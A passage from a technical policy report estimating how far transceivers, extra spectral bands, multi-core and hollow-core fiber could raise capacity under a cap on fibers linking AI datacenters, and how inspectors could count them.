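*Capacity of a Nonlinear Optical Channel with Finite Memory* (2014) describes a common approximation for this effect, called the Gaussian noise model, which treats the distortion as another source of random noise. In the model, the distortion grows with the cube of the signal power. Suppose a route has n spans (stretches of fiber between amplifiers), each amplifier adds noise A, and each span adds distortion kP³ when the signal power is P. Then:

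S/N = P ÷ [n × (A + kP³)]

At low power, amplifier noise dominates and more light improves the ratio, but at high power, distortion dominates and doubling the power cuts the ratio to a quarter. The ratio is highest when the distortion equals half the amplifier noise. The power at which this happens does not depend on n, so the best achievable ratio is inversely proportional to the length of the route. While the ratio is well above 1, each doubling of distance removes about one bit per symbol in each polarization.

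Kazakopoulos and Moustakas (2025), in *Spectral Efficiency Expression for the Non-Linear Schrödinger Channel*, find a similar peak with a different method. They start from the equation that describes how light travels in fiber and assume that amplifier noise is low. In their simulations, spectral efficiency rises with power, levels off and then falls. They attribute this to the Gordon-Haus effect, in which amplifier noise slightly changes a light pulse's frequency and therefore its arrival time.

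The exact limit is less certain than its general shape. *Capacity of a Nonlinear Optical Channel with Finite Memory* warns that common approximations can produce artifacts in capacity calculations, and better signal processing can remove some of the distortion. But the limit has been a good guide to what manufacturers can sell. In 2015 Winzer wrote that systems from 2013 could carry close to 20 terabits per second over about 1,000 kilometers, and that operators would want 75 terabits per second within eight years even if traffic grew by only 20 percent a year. He argued that the nonlinear limit made such 75-terabit systems impossible in the C-band. By 2024 the best commercial equipment had reached 38.4 terabits per second, over somewhat shorter distances.

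### How much room remains

The Gaussian noise model gives a rough estimate of how much room for improvement remains. For ordinary fiber with an amplifier every 80 kilometers and a full C-band, typical values for loss, amplifier noise and distortion give a best signal-to-noise ratio of about 700 after one span, counting distortion as noise. Dividing by the number of spans gives the ratio for longer routes. A 1,000-kilometer route, for example, has 12.5 spans and a ratio of 56, so its limit is 2 × log₂(57), or 11.7 bits per second per hertz.

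| Distance | Estimated limit (b/s/Hz) | Limit for the C-band (Tb/s) | Best equipment (b/s/Hz) | Possible further gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 18 | 88 | 8 | 2.3 times |
| 1,000 km | 11.7 | 56 | 6.7 to 8 | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
| 3,000 km | 8.6 | 41 | 6 | 1.4 times |

The equipment figures come from the trials above and assume that each 1.2T or 1.6T wavelength occupies 200 gigahertz. For 1,000 kilometers, the lower figure comes from Cisco's transmission of one terabit per second over 1,100 kilometers in a slot of about 150 gigahertz, and the upper figure comes from the Telstra trial over 736 kilometers. An error of 50 percent in the starting ratio would change each limit by a little over one bit per second per hertz.

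Better fiber has a higher limit. By this estimate, ordinary fiber the length of MAREA could carry about 6.5 bits per second per hertz, but the cable's 1.3-terabit wavelength reached 7.0. Undersea cables usually have lower-loss glass and shorter gaps between amplifiers. The Lumen trial also used low-loss fiber, so the limit on that route is probably more than 1.4 times what the trial achieved. Real systems always fall short of the limit, though, because transceivers add noise and operators keep a margin for aging and repairs.

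Yan Chao, of a state optical laboratory in China, estimates that standard fiber can carry at most about 100 terabits per second across the C-band and L-band together, according to Mediasat's *Chinese engineers push fiber to 3.2 Pbps on commercial hardware* (2026). About half of that would be in the C-band, close to the estimate for 1,000 kilometers. Malik says the industry is approaching the Shannon limit, so spectral efficiency is improving only incrementally and investment is going mainly into reducing cost, power and size.

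*The quest for high capacity, long reach, industrial strength networks*, a Ciena presentation (Wilson, 2025), gives a much higher figure for the theoretical capacity of a single strand, about 2.4 petabits (2,400 terabits) per second. Reaching that capacity over the C-band and L-band would require 250 bits per second per hertz, about 30 times what the best equipment achieves. A long link on those bands can't carry that much, so a regulator shouldn't use the figure to set a cap.

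Better coherent transceivers alone could therefore roughly double the traffic on a short link and increase it by perhaps half on a long one. If the number of fibers is capped, any larger increase would have to come from more spectrum or a different kind of fiber.

### Pluggable modules for links between datacenters

Ciena's 1.6T transceiver is embedded equipment, but AI companies have mostly connected their sites with pluggable modules. In March 2026, Marvell (2026), a chip company, announced what it called the first pluggable 1.6T module for this purpose. It has modes for links of 20 kilometers (a campus), 120 kilometers (a metropolitan area) and 1,000 kilometers (a region). Marvell expected to send samples to customers in the second half of the year. Ciena also announced modules of this type in March, according to Business Wire.

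The OIF's standard, 1600ZR, followed in September and covers links of up to 120 kilometers with no amplifier along the way. A second standard, 1600ZR+, will extend the reach to 1,000 kilometers, but the OIF was still working on it in September, according to Network World's *The race to 1.6T*. At that point, the first 1600ZR products were just entering tests of whether modules from different makers work together.

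The 1.6-terabit modules are coming later than the industry had hoped. In 2024 Gazettabyte reported that the OIF might finish both standards for them that year, with products to follow in 2026. In *The Terabit Leap* (2026), Fady Masoud of the equipment maker Nokia expects the modules to go on sale in mid to late 2027. Heat is one of the main difficulties, because the chip has to process twice as much data as in an 800G module, inside a case small enough to plug into a router.

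Moving from 800G to 1600ZR modules will double the rate per wavelength but increase capacity per fiber by at most 25 percent. An 800G module uses 150 gigahertz, so 32 of them fill the C-band and carry 25.6 terabits per second. A 1600ZR signal of 235 gigabaud needs at least 235 gigahertz, so at most 20 fit, carrying 32 terabits per second. The longer-range 1600ZR+ modules will gain less, because their target symbol rate is 247 to 263 gigabaud. At 263 gigabaud, only 18 would fit, carrying 28.8 terabits per second.

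Switching from pluggable modules to embedded equipment would add more capacity. In Xenos's comparison for links between datacenters in the same metropolitan area, a fiber using both the C-band and the L-band carries 51.2 terabits per second with 64 pluggable 800G wavelengths, or 76.8 with 48 embedded 1.6T wavelengths. She also describes a real AI network that uses the pluggable modules on each of its hundreds of fiber pairs. With that many fibers, the owner has more reason to save power and space than to save spectrum.

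A fiber cap would reverse that choice, because embedded equipment becomes worth its extra power and space once an owner can't add fibers. On routes of up to several hundred kilometers, embedded products on sale since 2024 could raise traffic per fiber by half. A regulator who based the cap on what AI networks carry over each fiber today would count only two-thirds of what those fibers could carry.

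## C-band plus L-band: more spectrum on the same fiber

Transceivers are close to the Shannon limit, so an owner who can't add fibers has to use more of the spectrum in each one to carry more traffic. Most long-distance systems began with the C-band alone, at wavelengths from 1,530 to 1,565 nanometers. The L-band starts where the C-band ends and runs to 1,625 nanometers. Adding the L-band roughly doubles a fiber's capacity, a one-time gain that would let an owner limited to ten fiber pairs carry about as much traffic as twenty pairs could with the C-band alone.

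### What the L-band requires

*Ultrawideband Systems and Networks* (2023) explains that glass fiber loses the least light in the C-band and L-band and that erbium amplifiers work efficiently there, which is why the industry settled on these wavelengths. But erbium amplifies the L-band less strongly than the C-band, so an L-band amplifier needs a longer piece of doped fiber and its own design.

A system that uses both bands usually separates them at each amplifier site, amplifies each one and recombines them. According to ISE Magazine, adding the L-band typically doubles the number of amplifiers and of the switches that route individual wavelengths. The owner also needs transceivers with lasers tuned to the new band.

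The wider spectrum worsens stimulated Raman scattering, in which light at shorter wavelengths transfers some of its power to light at longer wavelengths. *The Gaussian Noise Model in the Presence of Inter-channel Stimulated Raman Scattering* (2018) calculates that, in a system using both bands at the best signal power, some wavelengths lose as much as 3.7 decibels, or 57 percent of their power, while others rise to up to nearly double theirs. *Closed-form Expression for the Power Profile in Wideband Systems* (2025) shows that most of the transfer happens just after each amplifier, where the light is strongest.

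Operators correct for the leak by giving the shorter wavelengths extra power in advance. Nokia's *Breaking through network capacity limits* (2020) describes amplifiers that measure every wavelength and make this adjustment automatically. Long routes often also have equalizers, typically at every fifth span, to level out the remaining differences.

With these corrections, the leak reduces capacity only slightly. *Launch Power Optimization in super-(C+L) Systems* (Jiang, Pilori and colleagues, 2024) simulated a 1,000-kilometer route with and without the leak and found a 1.2 percent difference in capacity.

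### A doubling that happens once

The C-band is formally about 4.4 terahertz wide. Many commercial systems use 4.8 terahertz, which engineers often call the extended C-band. Adding an L-band of the same width brings the total to 9.6 terahertz. The newest amplifiers cover about 6 terahertz in each band, known as super C and super L, for a total of about 12 terahertz.

The table gives the capacity of one fiber pair in each direction at 8 bits per second per hertz, which Ciena's 1.6-terabit wavelengths achieve over several hundred kilometers.

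| Bands in use | Spectrum (THz) | Capacity each way (Tb/s) | Compared with the extended C-band |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-band, formal limits | 4.4 | 35 | 0.9 times |
| Extended C-band | 4.8 | 38.4 | 1 |
| C-band and L-band | 9.6 | 76.8 | 2 times |
| Super C and super L | about 12 | about 96 | 2.5 times |

Manufacturers' figures are similar. Bell Labs' *ICE6 800Gb/s high performance coherent optics* lists 42.4 terabits per second for a transceiver in the C-band and more than 80 in the C-band and L-band together. The product page gives a spectral efficiency of 8.8 bits per second per hertz, which is probably achievable only on short links.

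In practice the gain can be less than twofold. According to Ciena's *The benefits of an integrated CL band photonic line system*, amplifiers designed for the C-band alone perform worse after an L-band upgrade, and technicians can't fully recalibrate them while the C-band carries live traffic. Ciena sells a competing design, but its explanation is plausible.

Capacity also falls with distance. Jiang and colleagues' simulated system, which used about 12 terahertz of spectrum, carried 87.4 terabits per second over 300 kilometers, 67.5 over 1,000 and 46.1 over 3,000. Raman amplification could raise capacity on the longest route by 60 percent. It uses the leak deliberately, by shining extra lasers into the fiber that pass their power to the signal.

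A forecast of how fast a cap on the number of fibers loosens should treat the L-band as a one-time gain. Better transceivers quadrupled the C-band's top capacity between 2011 and 2024, a doubling every 6.5 years. If an owner also lit the L-band during that time, the fiber's capacity rose eightfold, a doubling every 4.3 years. Extending the faster rate into the future would assume another band as good as the L-band, and glass fiber doesn't have one. Widening the spectrum from 9.6 to 12 terahertz adds only 25 percent more spectrum.

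### Deployments on land

*Opportunities and Challenges of C+L Transmission Systems* (Cantono, Schmogrow and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's experience of running a global network with both bands. The L-band spread slowly elsewhere. *World Record 402 Tb/s Transmission in a Standard Commercially Available Optical Fiber* (2024), an announcement by Japan's national communications research institute, NICT, still described systems in use as typically having only the C-band and "occasionally" the L-band. A regulator would therefore have to check each route, because some owners have already doubled their spectrum by adding the L-band and others still can.

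Operators are now moving past the usual 9.6 terahertz. *Nokia and Arelion expand fibre spectrum by 21% in 500km optical trial* (Daws, 2026) reported in October that Nokia and the network operator Arelion gained 21 percent more usable spectrum by testing super C and super L over 500 kilometers between Amsterdam and London. If they started from 9.6 terahertz, the new total was about 11.6. The trial used 400G and 800G pluggable modules, the type that AI companies mostly use between their sites.

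A link in Qingdao, China, adds the S-band (1,460 to 1,530 nanometers) to the C- and L-bands. *Chinese team builds first commercial '3-lane highway' in optical fibre* (Kong, 2026) describes the link as a commercial test bed that joins major computing facilities 35 kilometers apart.

Other new equipment is for owners with plenty of fiber. In March 2026, the component maker Coherent (2026) announced an amplifier card that fits in a single slot about 4.4 centimeters high and serves four fiber pairs, each carrying both bands. Nokia (2026) announced a compact amplifier for many fibers the same month. According to RCR Wireless, Ciena's Hyper Rail system lights whole fiber pairs at once instead of adding one wavelength at a time.

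The L-band matters more to owners who are short of fiber. In its 2020 paper, Nokia recommended it mainly to operators who leased their fibers and found a second pair too expensive. A fiber cap would put every owner in a similar position.

### Records with more than two bands

Researchers have also sent data in bands other than C and L. In a 2024 laboratory test, NICT and its partners reached 402 terabits per second over 50 kilometers of fiber. They used 37.6 terahertz of spectrum in six bands, which required six kinds of doped-fiber amplifier as well as Raman amplification.

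Two years later the institute sent 450 terabits per second over ordinary fiber already in the ground (NICT, *World Record*, 2026). The signal used 42.4 terahertz of spectrum across five bands and traveled 39 kilometers through London, from University College London to a datacenter in Docklands and back.

Reaching 450 terabits per second would require ideal error correction. *450 Tb/s GMI Transmission Over 42.4 THz* reports a rate of 418 terabits per second with real error-correcting codes, still more than five times the 76.8 terabits per second that a pair can carry in the C-band and L-band. But the team filled much of the spectrum with shaped noise instead of data channels, and processed the received signals afterward rather than in real time. The result is good evidence of what old fiber can carry, but no system with this capacity is commercially available yet.

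Each added band also adds less capacity. In NICT's list of its own experiments, spectrum grew 2.2-fold between 2022 and 2026 but capacity grew only 1.8-fold. *423.7 + 426.5 Tb/s GMI Bi-Directional HCF Transmission* (Yang, Aparecido and colleagues, 2026) states that such experiments have nearly exhausted the range of wavelengths that conventional fiber carries with low loss.

Total capacity is much lower over long distances. Shimizu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *133-Tbps 1040-km (13×80 km) Lumped-Amplified Transmission*, sent 133 terabits per second over 1,040 kilometers, using four bands and passing the data 13 times around an 80-kilometer loop of fiber. Yang, Sillekens and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of SCL-Band Transmission*, used three bands on a fiber with especially low loss. A team at the Japanese telecoms company NTT sent 100 terabits per second over 2,000 kilometers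 with three bands, according to GlobeNewswire's *Researchers send 100 Tb/s of data over 2,000 km* (2026).

| Experiment | Distance (km) | Bands | Capacity (Tb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICT, 2026 | 39 | 5 | 450 |
| NICT, 2024 | 50 | 6 | 402 |
| Shimizu and colleagues, 2024 | 1,040 | 4 | 133 |
| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | 1,552 | 3 | 100.8 |
| NTT, 2026 | 2,000 | 3 | over 100 |

The short-distance records depend on bands in which light fades quickly. In the O-band, at 1,260 to 1,360 nanometers, light loses half its power about every 9 kilometers, compared with every 15 kilometers in the C-band. About 5 percent of the power is left after 39 kilometers, which a receiver can still use after amplification at the far end. After 80 kilometers, a common distance between amplifiers, about 0.2 percent is left, roughly a tenth of what remains in the C-band. Amplifiers would have to make up that difference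 at every site, adding more noise each time.

More power also leaks between wavelengths as the spectrum widens. In Shimizu and colleagues' experiment, the shortest wavelength lost nearly three-quarters of its power to the others in each 80-kilometer span, in addition to the ordinary loss in the glass. The researchers had to use a simpler signal in the S-band, with 16 combinations per polarization instead of 64. *Optimization of Long-Haul C+L+S Systems* (2024) calls the S-band's performance on long routes "somewhat disappointing". In its simulation, the worst S-band channels had a signal-to-noise ratio about a sixth of that in the L-band.

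At around 1,000 kilometers, the best laboratory result is about twice the 67.5 terabits per second that Jiang and colleagues simulated for super C and super L. The comparison is rough because the simulated route had 100 kilometers between amplifiers instead of 80. Extra bands might eventually double capacity again on long routes, and could multiply it by about five on links within a metropolitan area.

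### What an inspector could see

Adding the L-band to a route built for the C-band requires work at every amplifier site, whereas swapping transceivers does not. *Implementing Digital Twin in Field-Deployed Optical Networks* (2023) describes a 469-kilometer China Unicom link with both bands and six spans, so upgrading a route like it would involve five sites between the ends. A 1,000-kilometer route with a hut every 80 kilometers has about 12. Ciena notes that the older upgrade method doubles the number of amplifier cards in each hut and the space they take up. An inspector could find the added cards by looking inside the huts and checking serial numbers against a list, and a rule requiring approval for upgrades could make use of such inspections.

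But many newer routes wouldn't show these signs. Ciena and Nokia offer amplifiers that cover both bands from the day the route opens. To light the L-band later, the operator adds equipment only at the stations where wavelengths join or leave the route. Nokia points out that these stations are usually in staffed offices and datacenters, so nobody has to visit the remote huts. Ciena's version also uses no more cards in a hut than a C-band system.

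Measuring the light on the fiber may not show whether the L-band is in use either. Ciena's system fills unused channels with artificial noise so that the amplifiers behave as if both bands were full. A simple power meter would detect light across the L-band whether or not it carried data. It is safer to record which bands the amplifiers support and assume that the owner will use all of them. Counting amplifier cards would be misleading, since one of Coherent's cards serves four fiber pairs.

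Short links are the hardest to inspect. A 35-kilometer link like the one in Qingdao normally needs no amplifier along the way, so its owner could add a band without working outside the two buildings it connects. Extra bands also add the most capacity on short links.

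## Multi-core fiber: what counts as one fiber

New transceivers and extra bands raise the capacity of fiber already in the ground, while multi-core fiber has to be newly installed. It is a single strand, as thin as an ordinary one, with several cores (light paths) inside. Manufacturers are building versions with two and four cores, and researchers have sent data through versions with 12 and 19. Under a cap on the number of fibers, an owner who replaces ordinary strands with four-core ones can carry about four times the traffic without raising the count.

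### Separate cores and mixed cores

An ordinary strand is 125 micrometers thick, and its core takes up less than a tenth of that width. The rest is cladding, the glass that keeps the light in the core. There is room for more cores, but light leaks between cores that are close together, and the leakage builds up along the length of the strand.

In uncoupled multi-core fiber, the cores are far enough apart that light leaking between them hardly matters. Senko's *Application Note Multicore Fibers* (2026) describes a typical design with four cores in a strand of standard thickness. A "trench", a ring of glass with a lower refractive index, surrounds each core and helps keep its light in. Each core then works like a separate fiber, with its own transceivers and amplifiers.

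In coupled-core fiber, the cores are so close together that their signals mix, and a processor at the receiving end separates them again. Engineers call this technique MIMO, for "multiple input, multiple output". Suppose x is the list of signals that enter the fiber. The receiver gets

y = Hx + noise

where the matrix H describes how the fiber mixed the signals. The processor estimates H and reverses its effect. It has to keep updating the estimate, because H changes as wind or temperature moves the cable. Ordinary coherent receivers already do this on a small scale when they separate the two polarizations of light.

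Coupling the cores allows more than ten to fit in a strand of standard thickness. NICT's *World's First Standard Cladding Diameter 19-core Optical Fiber with Record Transmission Capacity* (2023) reports 1.7 petabits (1,700 terabits) per second through 19 coupled cores over 63.5 kilometers. By 2025 researchers had sent 1.02 petabits per second over 1,808 kilometers of 19-core fiber, a result cited in *On the SNR Statistics in Coupled-Core Multi-Core Fiber Transmissions with Mode-Dependent Loss* (2026).

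The drawback is the extra computing. Twelve coupled cores with two polarizations carry 24 signals. Each output of the processor depends on all 24 inputs, so the processor needs 24 × 24 = 576 digital filters. Twelve separate fibers need only 12 × (2 × 2) = 48, so the coupled fiber needs roughly 12 times as much filtering for the same data.

### Twelve cores over 1,017 kilometers

The strongest test of coupled-core fiber in an installed cable dates from September 2024, when Kawai, Shibahara and colleagues sent 389.3 terabits per second over 1,017 kilometers using only the C-band (*389.3-Tb/s 1017-km C-band Transmission*).

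The cable is only 4.86 kilometers long. According to NTT's *World's first space division multiplexing long-distance optical transmission experiment* (2024), it runs mostly through tunnels at the company's research center in Yokosuka, with a short stretch between utility poles. The team joined 11 of the cable's fibers end to end to make a 53.5-kilometer span with 15 splices and three connectors. They then sent the light around this loop 19 times, amplifying it on each lap.

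The signal had 31 wavelengths, each running at 140 gigabaud in a slot 150 gigahertz wide, for a total of 4.65 terahertz. Each wavelength carried an average of 12.55 terabits per second, spread over the 12 cores:

12.55 ÷ 12 = 1.05 Tb/s per wavelength in each core

31 × 1.05 = about 32.4 Tb/s in each core

That is 7.0 bits per second per hertz in each core, similar to what the best commercial equipment achieves over one ordinary fiber at about this distance. Twelve coupled cores can therefore carry about as much as 12 separate fibers. Over 1,017 kilometers, the system carries about ten times the 38.4 terabits per second that today's best equipment can send through the C-band. NTT says it has more than 50 times the capacity of current systems, based on a fiber carrying 8 terabits per second in 80 wavelengths of 100 gigabits per second each.

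For a model a hundred times the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one exchange of gradients would take about 17 seconds over an ordinary fiber pair, nearly three times as long as a training step. A tenfold gain in capacity, using a pair of these 12-core strands, would cut that to 1.7 seconds, which is shorter than a step.

Distance made the processing harder, but only gradually. After 1,017 kilometers, a single pulse's energy was spread over about 2.1 nanoseconds, the length of nearly 300 symbols. The spread grows with the square root of the distance, so doubling the route would increase it by 41 percent. It also stayed steady during a one-hour test over 428 kilometers, which suggests that a processor could track the changes in a real cable.

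Kawai and colleagues conclude that the results support future deployment. They don't list what a commercial version still needs, but their setup differs from one in several ways. They tested one wavelength at a time and filled the rest of the band with noise. They made the signals for the 12 cores by splitting and delaying a single signal, and they used a single receiver for each core in turn. Computers later separated the signals from recordings. A working link would need separate transmitters and receivers for every core and a chip that could separate 24 signals in real time. NTT expects networks of this kind in the 2030s.

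### Short links on land and long ones under the sea

The commercial products so far have uncoupled cores, and on land they are mostly for short links. In March 2026 the fiber companies AFL, Corning and Sumitomo Electric and the transceiver maker TeraHop began work on a shared specification for four-core fiber, called SDM4. AFL's *Fiber optics industry leaders announce collaboration to define a new multicore fiber* (2026) describes its main uses as links within a campus and other short connections, all without amplifiers. These links would use the O-band, where light fades too quickly for long routes.

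Companies are also developing transceivers for such links. Hyper Photonix (2026) demonstrated a prototype that sends 1.6 terabits per second over Corning's four-core fiber and planned a production version for the third quarter of that year. The prototype combines eight 200-gigabit streams, whereas Ciena sends 1.6 terabits on a single wavelength. If each stream has its own core, a link needs two four-core strands in each direction instead of eight ordinary ones. In September, Lightera (2026) announced that its multi-core fiber was part of an OIF demonstration of equipment from several makers working together.

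The evidence for links across a city comes from a trial in London, where the fiber maker STL and the network operator Colt tested four-core fiber over about 9 and 63 kilometers at 800 gigabits per second. Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *STL and Colt Complete Multi-Core Fiber Trial in London Metro Network* reports stable performance, including in tests for leakage between cores. A cap on fibers between nearby datacenters would apply at these distances.

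Long-haul multi-core products are for undersea cables, where space is scarce. NTT (2026) puts the limit for current undersea cables at 48 strands, or 24 pairs. A land cable can hold thousands of strands. The first commercial undersea system with multi-core fiber is the Taiwan–Philippines–United States cable, which NEC is building for Google. According to SubTel Forum, adding strands instead would make a cable wider and heavier, and it would take longer to make, test and repair.

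That cable has two-core fiber only on its branches to Taiwan and the Philippines, not on the main trunk across the Pacific, according to the Daily Tribune's *Country among biggest gainer from NEC cable bid* (2026). In May 2026 the Philippine landing station was complete, and the whole system was due to enter service later that year. Tagare (2025), in *Takeaways From Lisbon SubOptic 2025*, had already described NEC's two-core cable in the Pacific as working, perhaps because NEC had finished laying that section.

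In September 2026 Meta announced Petal, a much longer cable that will run 7,000 kilometers between the United States and France. It should enter service in 2029 and carry one petabit per second. *Inside Petal* (Rivera Hartling, Pecci and Mitchell, 2026) compares it with Anjana, an earlier Meta cable with half the capacity. Both have 24 fiber pairs, but each of Petal's strands has two cores. Each pair of cores will carry about 21 terabits per second, the same as each fiber pair in Anjana, so all of the added capacity comes from the extra cores. NTT hopes to deploy an undersea cable with 48 four-core strands (192 cores) around 2029.

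These cables are evidence that multi-core fiber works over long distances, but weaker evidence that AI developers will use it to train models across an ocean. Brian Lavallée of Ciena told RCR Wireless News, in *TPN picks Ciena to boost subsea connectivity in APAC* (2026), that most distributed training takes place over much shorter distances because of the delay. For a fiber cap, it matters more when similar products will reach long routes on land.

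### Obstacles, and how a cap would change them

Multi-core fiber is harder to install than ordinary fiber. Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Optical Fiber Manufacturers Collaborating to Define Multicore Fiber Specifications* quotes Alan Keizer, an adviser at AFL, on the difficulties. A technician joining two multi-core strands has to rotate them until every core lines up with its counterpart, which takes time. Most transceivers are made for single-core fiber, so a link also needs a fan-in device at one end, to feed separate strands into the cores, and a fan-out device at the other. Testing is also more complicated because each strand contains several signal paths, any of which can develop a fault.

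Splicing seems to be the easiest of these to solve. Kawai and colleagues lost less than 0.1 decibels, or about 2 percent of the light, at each splice, even with 12 cores. But each 53.5-kilometer span lost 12.1 decibels in total, and the glass accounts for only about 9.4 of them. The splices, connectors and fan devices together account for the other 2.7, which cut the remaining light nearly in half.

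Every core also needs amplification. Petal's route will need around 100 repeaters (undersea amplifier housings), and Mediasat's *Meta to lay a 1 Pbps internet cable across the Atlantic* (2026) reports that each will contain 96 amplifiers (24 pairs × 2 strands × 2 cores). The repeater takes the light out of each core, boosts it and feeds it back in. Unless one device could amplify several cores, an owner who replaced ordinary strands with four-core ones on a long land route would need about four times as many amplifiers in every hut, and an inspector could look for the extra ones.

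Standards are also incomplete. In slides for an International Telecommunication Union workshop, TeraHop noted that existing rules for one important measurement, how much the two polarizations drift apart in time, focus on links longer than 40 kilometers and offer only guidance for shorter ones.

Price is probably the largest obstacle to adopting multi-core fiber. Keizer notes that ordinary fiber is cheap and widely available, so multi-core fiber needs a substantial advantage to justify its cost. A fiber cap would create that advantage, because the owner could no longer add ordinary strands. Meta's engineers considered three ways to double Anjana's capacity: 48 ordinary fiber pairs, 24 pairs with the L-band added, or 24 pairs of two-core fiber. A cap of 24 fiber pairs would have ruled out only the first. Slow adoption today is therefore weak evidence that multi-core fiber would spread slowly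 under a cap.

The owner would still have to install a new cable, since nobody can add cores to a strand already in the ground. They would pull the cable through a duct if the route has a usable one, and dig if it doesn't. A regulator is more likely to notice this work than a change of transceivers, provided the cap covers replacement cables.

### Fiber, core or spatial channel

A cap on "fibers" lets the owner use strands with more cores. Under a limit of ten fiber pairs, four-core strands can carry about as much traffic as 40 ordinary pairs, and 12-core strands about as much as 120. A cap on "cores" closes this loophole, because ten four-core pairs would count as 40.

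Counting cores also works when they are coupled, since the 12-core fiber carries about 12 times as much as one core. The term "light path" is riskier because the signals in coupled-core fiber mix along the way. No core carries one signal from end to end, so an owner could claim that the whole strand is a single path.

But a core can be wide enough to carry several modes, which are distinct patterns of light. Each mode can carry its own data at the same wavelength, and a MIMO processor separates them at the far end. Researchers have sent 273.6 terabits per second over 1,001 kilometers of single-core, 15-mode fiber. According to NICT (2025), large differences in how the modes travel limited this result, and coupled cores suit long distances better because light travels through all of them in the same way. Even so, the 15-mode fiber carried about seven times as much as the best commercial equipment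 sends through an ordinary fiber's C-band, and it would count as only one core under a cap on cores.

The two methods can also be combined. *Record-Breaking 1935.6 bit/s/Hz Spectral Efficiency in 19-Ring-Core Fiber Transmission* (2025) reports an estimated 25.24 petabits per second over 10 kilometers of fiber with 19 cores and several modes in each, an average of about 1.3 petabits per second per core. The fiber was twice the standard thickness and the distance was short, so this result does not yet undermine a cap on long routes.

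The spatial channel is a better unit. It is one mode in one core, with both polarizations counted together. The table compares the three units for a single pair of strands. The four-core figure assumes that each core matches an ordinary fiber.

| Type of strand | Distance (km) | Fibers | Cores | Spatial channels | Capacity each way (Tb/s) | Per spatial channel (Tb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
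| Ordinary, best C-band equipment | several hundred | 1 | 1 | 1 | 38.4 | 38 |
| Two-core, as planned for Petal | 7,000 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 42 | 21 |
| Four-core, uncoupled | several hundred | 1 | 4 | 4 | 154 | 38 |
| 12-core, coupled | 1,017 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 389 | 32 |
| One core with 15 modes | 1,001 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 274 | 18 |

Across these examples, capacity varies tenfold per strand and thirteenfold per core, but only about twofold per spatial channel. A cap on spatial channels would still allow more capacity as transceivers improve and owners light more bands. The same would happen if the regulator assigned each type of fiber a fixed capacity and never updated it.

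The definition should count modes at the shortest wavelength the link uses, because the number of modes in a core depends on the wavelength. A core that carries one mode in the C-band may carry several at shorter wavelengths. The definition should also count each direction separately. TechRadar's *Meta unfurls Petal, a 1,000,000 Gbps internet cable 4,300 miles long* reports 48 spatial channels, but the cable has 48 in each direction, or 96 in total.

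"Fiber pair" is already ambiguous in the industry. Rivera Hartling and colleagues describe Petal as a system of 24 fiber pairs, equivalent to 48. The Daily Tribune counts four fiber pairs between Taiwan and the Philippines, which could mean four pairs of two-core strands or two such pairs counted as four. Some operators also sell "virtual fiber pairs", which Lavallée describes as blocks of spectrum. Several customers can each hold one on the same physical pair, so a regulator who relied on lease contracts could count that pair several times.

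Inspectors would also have to know where to count. Multi-core strands can have the same outer thickness as ordinary ones, so counting strands would not reveal the extra cores. NTT's undersea system includes a joint box that connects each four-core strand to four ordinary fibers on land, so an inspector could get the right count at the landing station. But if transceivers with built-in multi-core connections become common, counting four-core strands there would miss three-quarters of the cores. The inspector would then need the manufacturer's records or a microscope image of the end of the strand. Counting modes would take a separate optical test.

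## Hollow-core fiber: lower loss, wider spectrum and two-way traffic on one strand

Hollow-core fiber guides light through air instead of solid glass. Like multi-core fiber, it requires a new cable. But each strand has a single core, so it would count as one ordinary fiber even under a cap on cores. On routes of about 1,000 kilometers, a hollow strand carries at most about 1.5 times as much traffic in one direction as a glass strand over the same bands. It can also carry traffic in both directions at once on the same wavelengths, which doubles the capacity of a pair. An owner who replaced glass pairs with hollow ones could therefore carry roughly two to three times as much traffic under the same cap on fiber pairs.

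### How thin glass keeps light in a hollow center

The glass core of an ordinary fiber has a higher refractive index than the cladding, meaning that light travels more slowly in the core. Light that strikes the boundary at a shallow angle therefore reflects back into the core. Air has a lower index than glass, so a hollow core can't confine light this way. Current designs instead surround the hollow core with a ring of tiny glass tubes whose walls are about a micrometer thick or less.

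Each wall reflects light from both its front and its back surface. At most wavelengths the two reflections reinforce each other and send the light back to the center. At a few wavelengths they cancel, and the light escapes through the glass. Those wavelengths are approximately:

**λ = 2t × √(n² − 1) ÷ m**

Here t is the wall thickness, n is the refractive index of the glass (about 1.44) and m is any whole number. For a wall 0.5 micrometers thick, the longest such wavelength is 2 × 0.5 × 1.04 = 1.04 micrometers. Telecom systems use bands between 1.26 and 1.63 micrometers, so a fiber with these walls can hold light in all of them. A manufacturer can shift the usable range by changing the wall thickness.

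A single wall still lets some light leak out, so manufacturers place smaller tubes inside the larger ones. Saber and Jiang (2026) report in *Beyond Silica Assumptions* that loss with this design fell from 0.65 decibels per kilometer in 2019 to 0.174 in 2022 and then to 0.091. Well over 99 percent of the light's power now travels in air.

### What changes when light travels through air

With a loss of 0.091 decibels per kilometer, light in hollow-core fiber loses half its power every 33 kilometers, compared with every 15 in ordinary fiber. After 80 kilometers, about 19 percent of the power is left, instead of less than 3 percent. An owner can use the extra power to get a cleaner signal or to place amplifiers farther apart. However, the record low loss comes from a 15-kilometer strand, and Saber and Jiang caution that such figures leave out absorption by gas inside the fiber.

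Hollow-core fiber also has low loss over a wider range of wavelengths. Loss stayed below 0.1 decibels per kilometer across about 18 terahertz of spectrum, and *Transition-Aware Routing in Hybrid Hollow-Core/Single-Mode Fiber Networks* (Saber and Jiang, 2026) cites a loss below 0.2 across 66 terahertz. Super C and super L together cover about 12 terahertz. For now, owners can use little of the extra spectrum on long routes, because mature amplifiers exist only for the C-band and L-band.

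Air also distorts intense light far less than glass does. The coefficient that measures this distortion is about 2,600 times smaller in hollow-core fiber, so an owner can send much more power through it. The added power increases capacity only modestly, because capacity grows with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio and transceiver noise soon becomes the limit. In *System-Level Limits of Higher-Order QAM in Hollow-Core Fiber Systems* (Saber and Jiang, 2026), a very good transceiver has a signal-to-noise ratio of at most about 340 at 64 gigabaud and 130 at 128 gigabaud, even over a perfect fiber.

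The larger benefit is distance. By the same calculation, a 64-gigabaud signal with 64 combinations per polarization can travel about 2,275 kilometers through hollow-core fiber, compared with 415 through glass.

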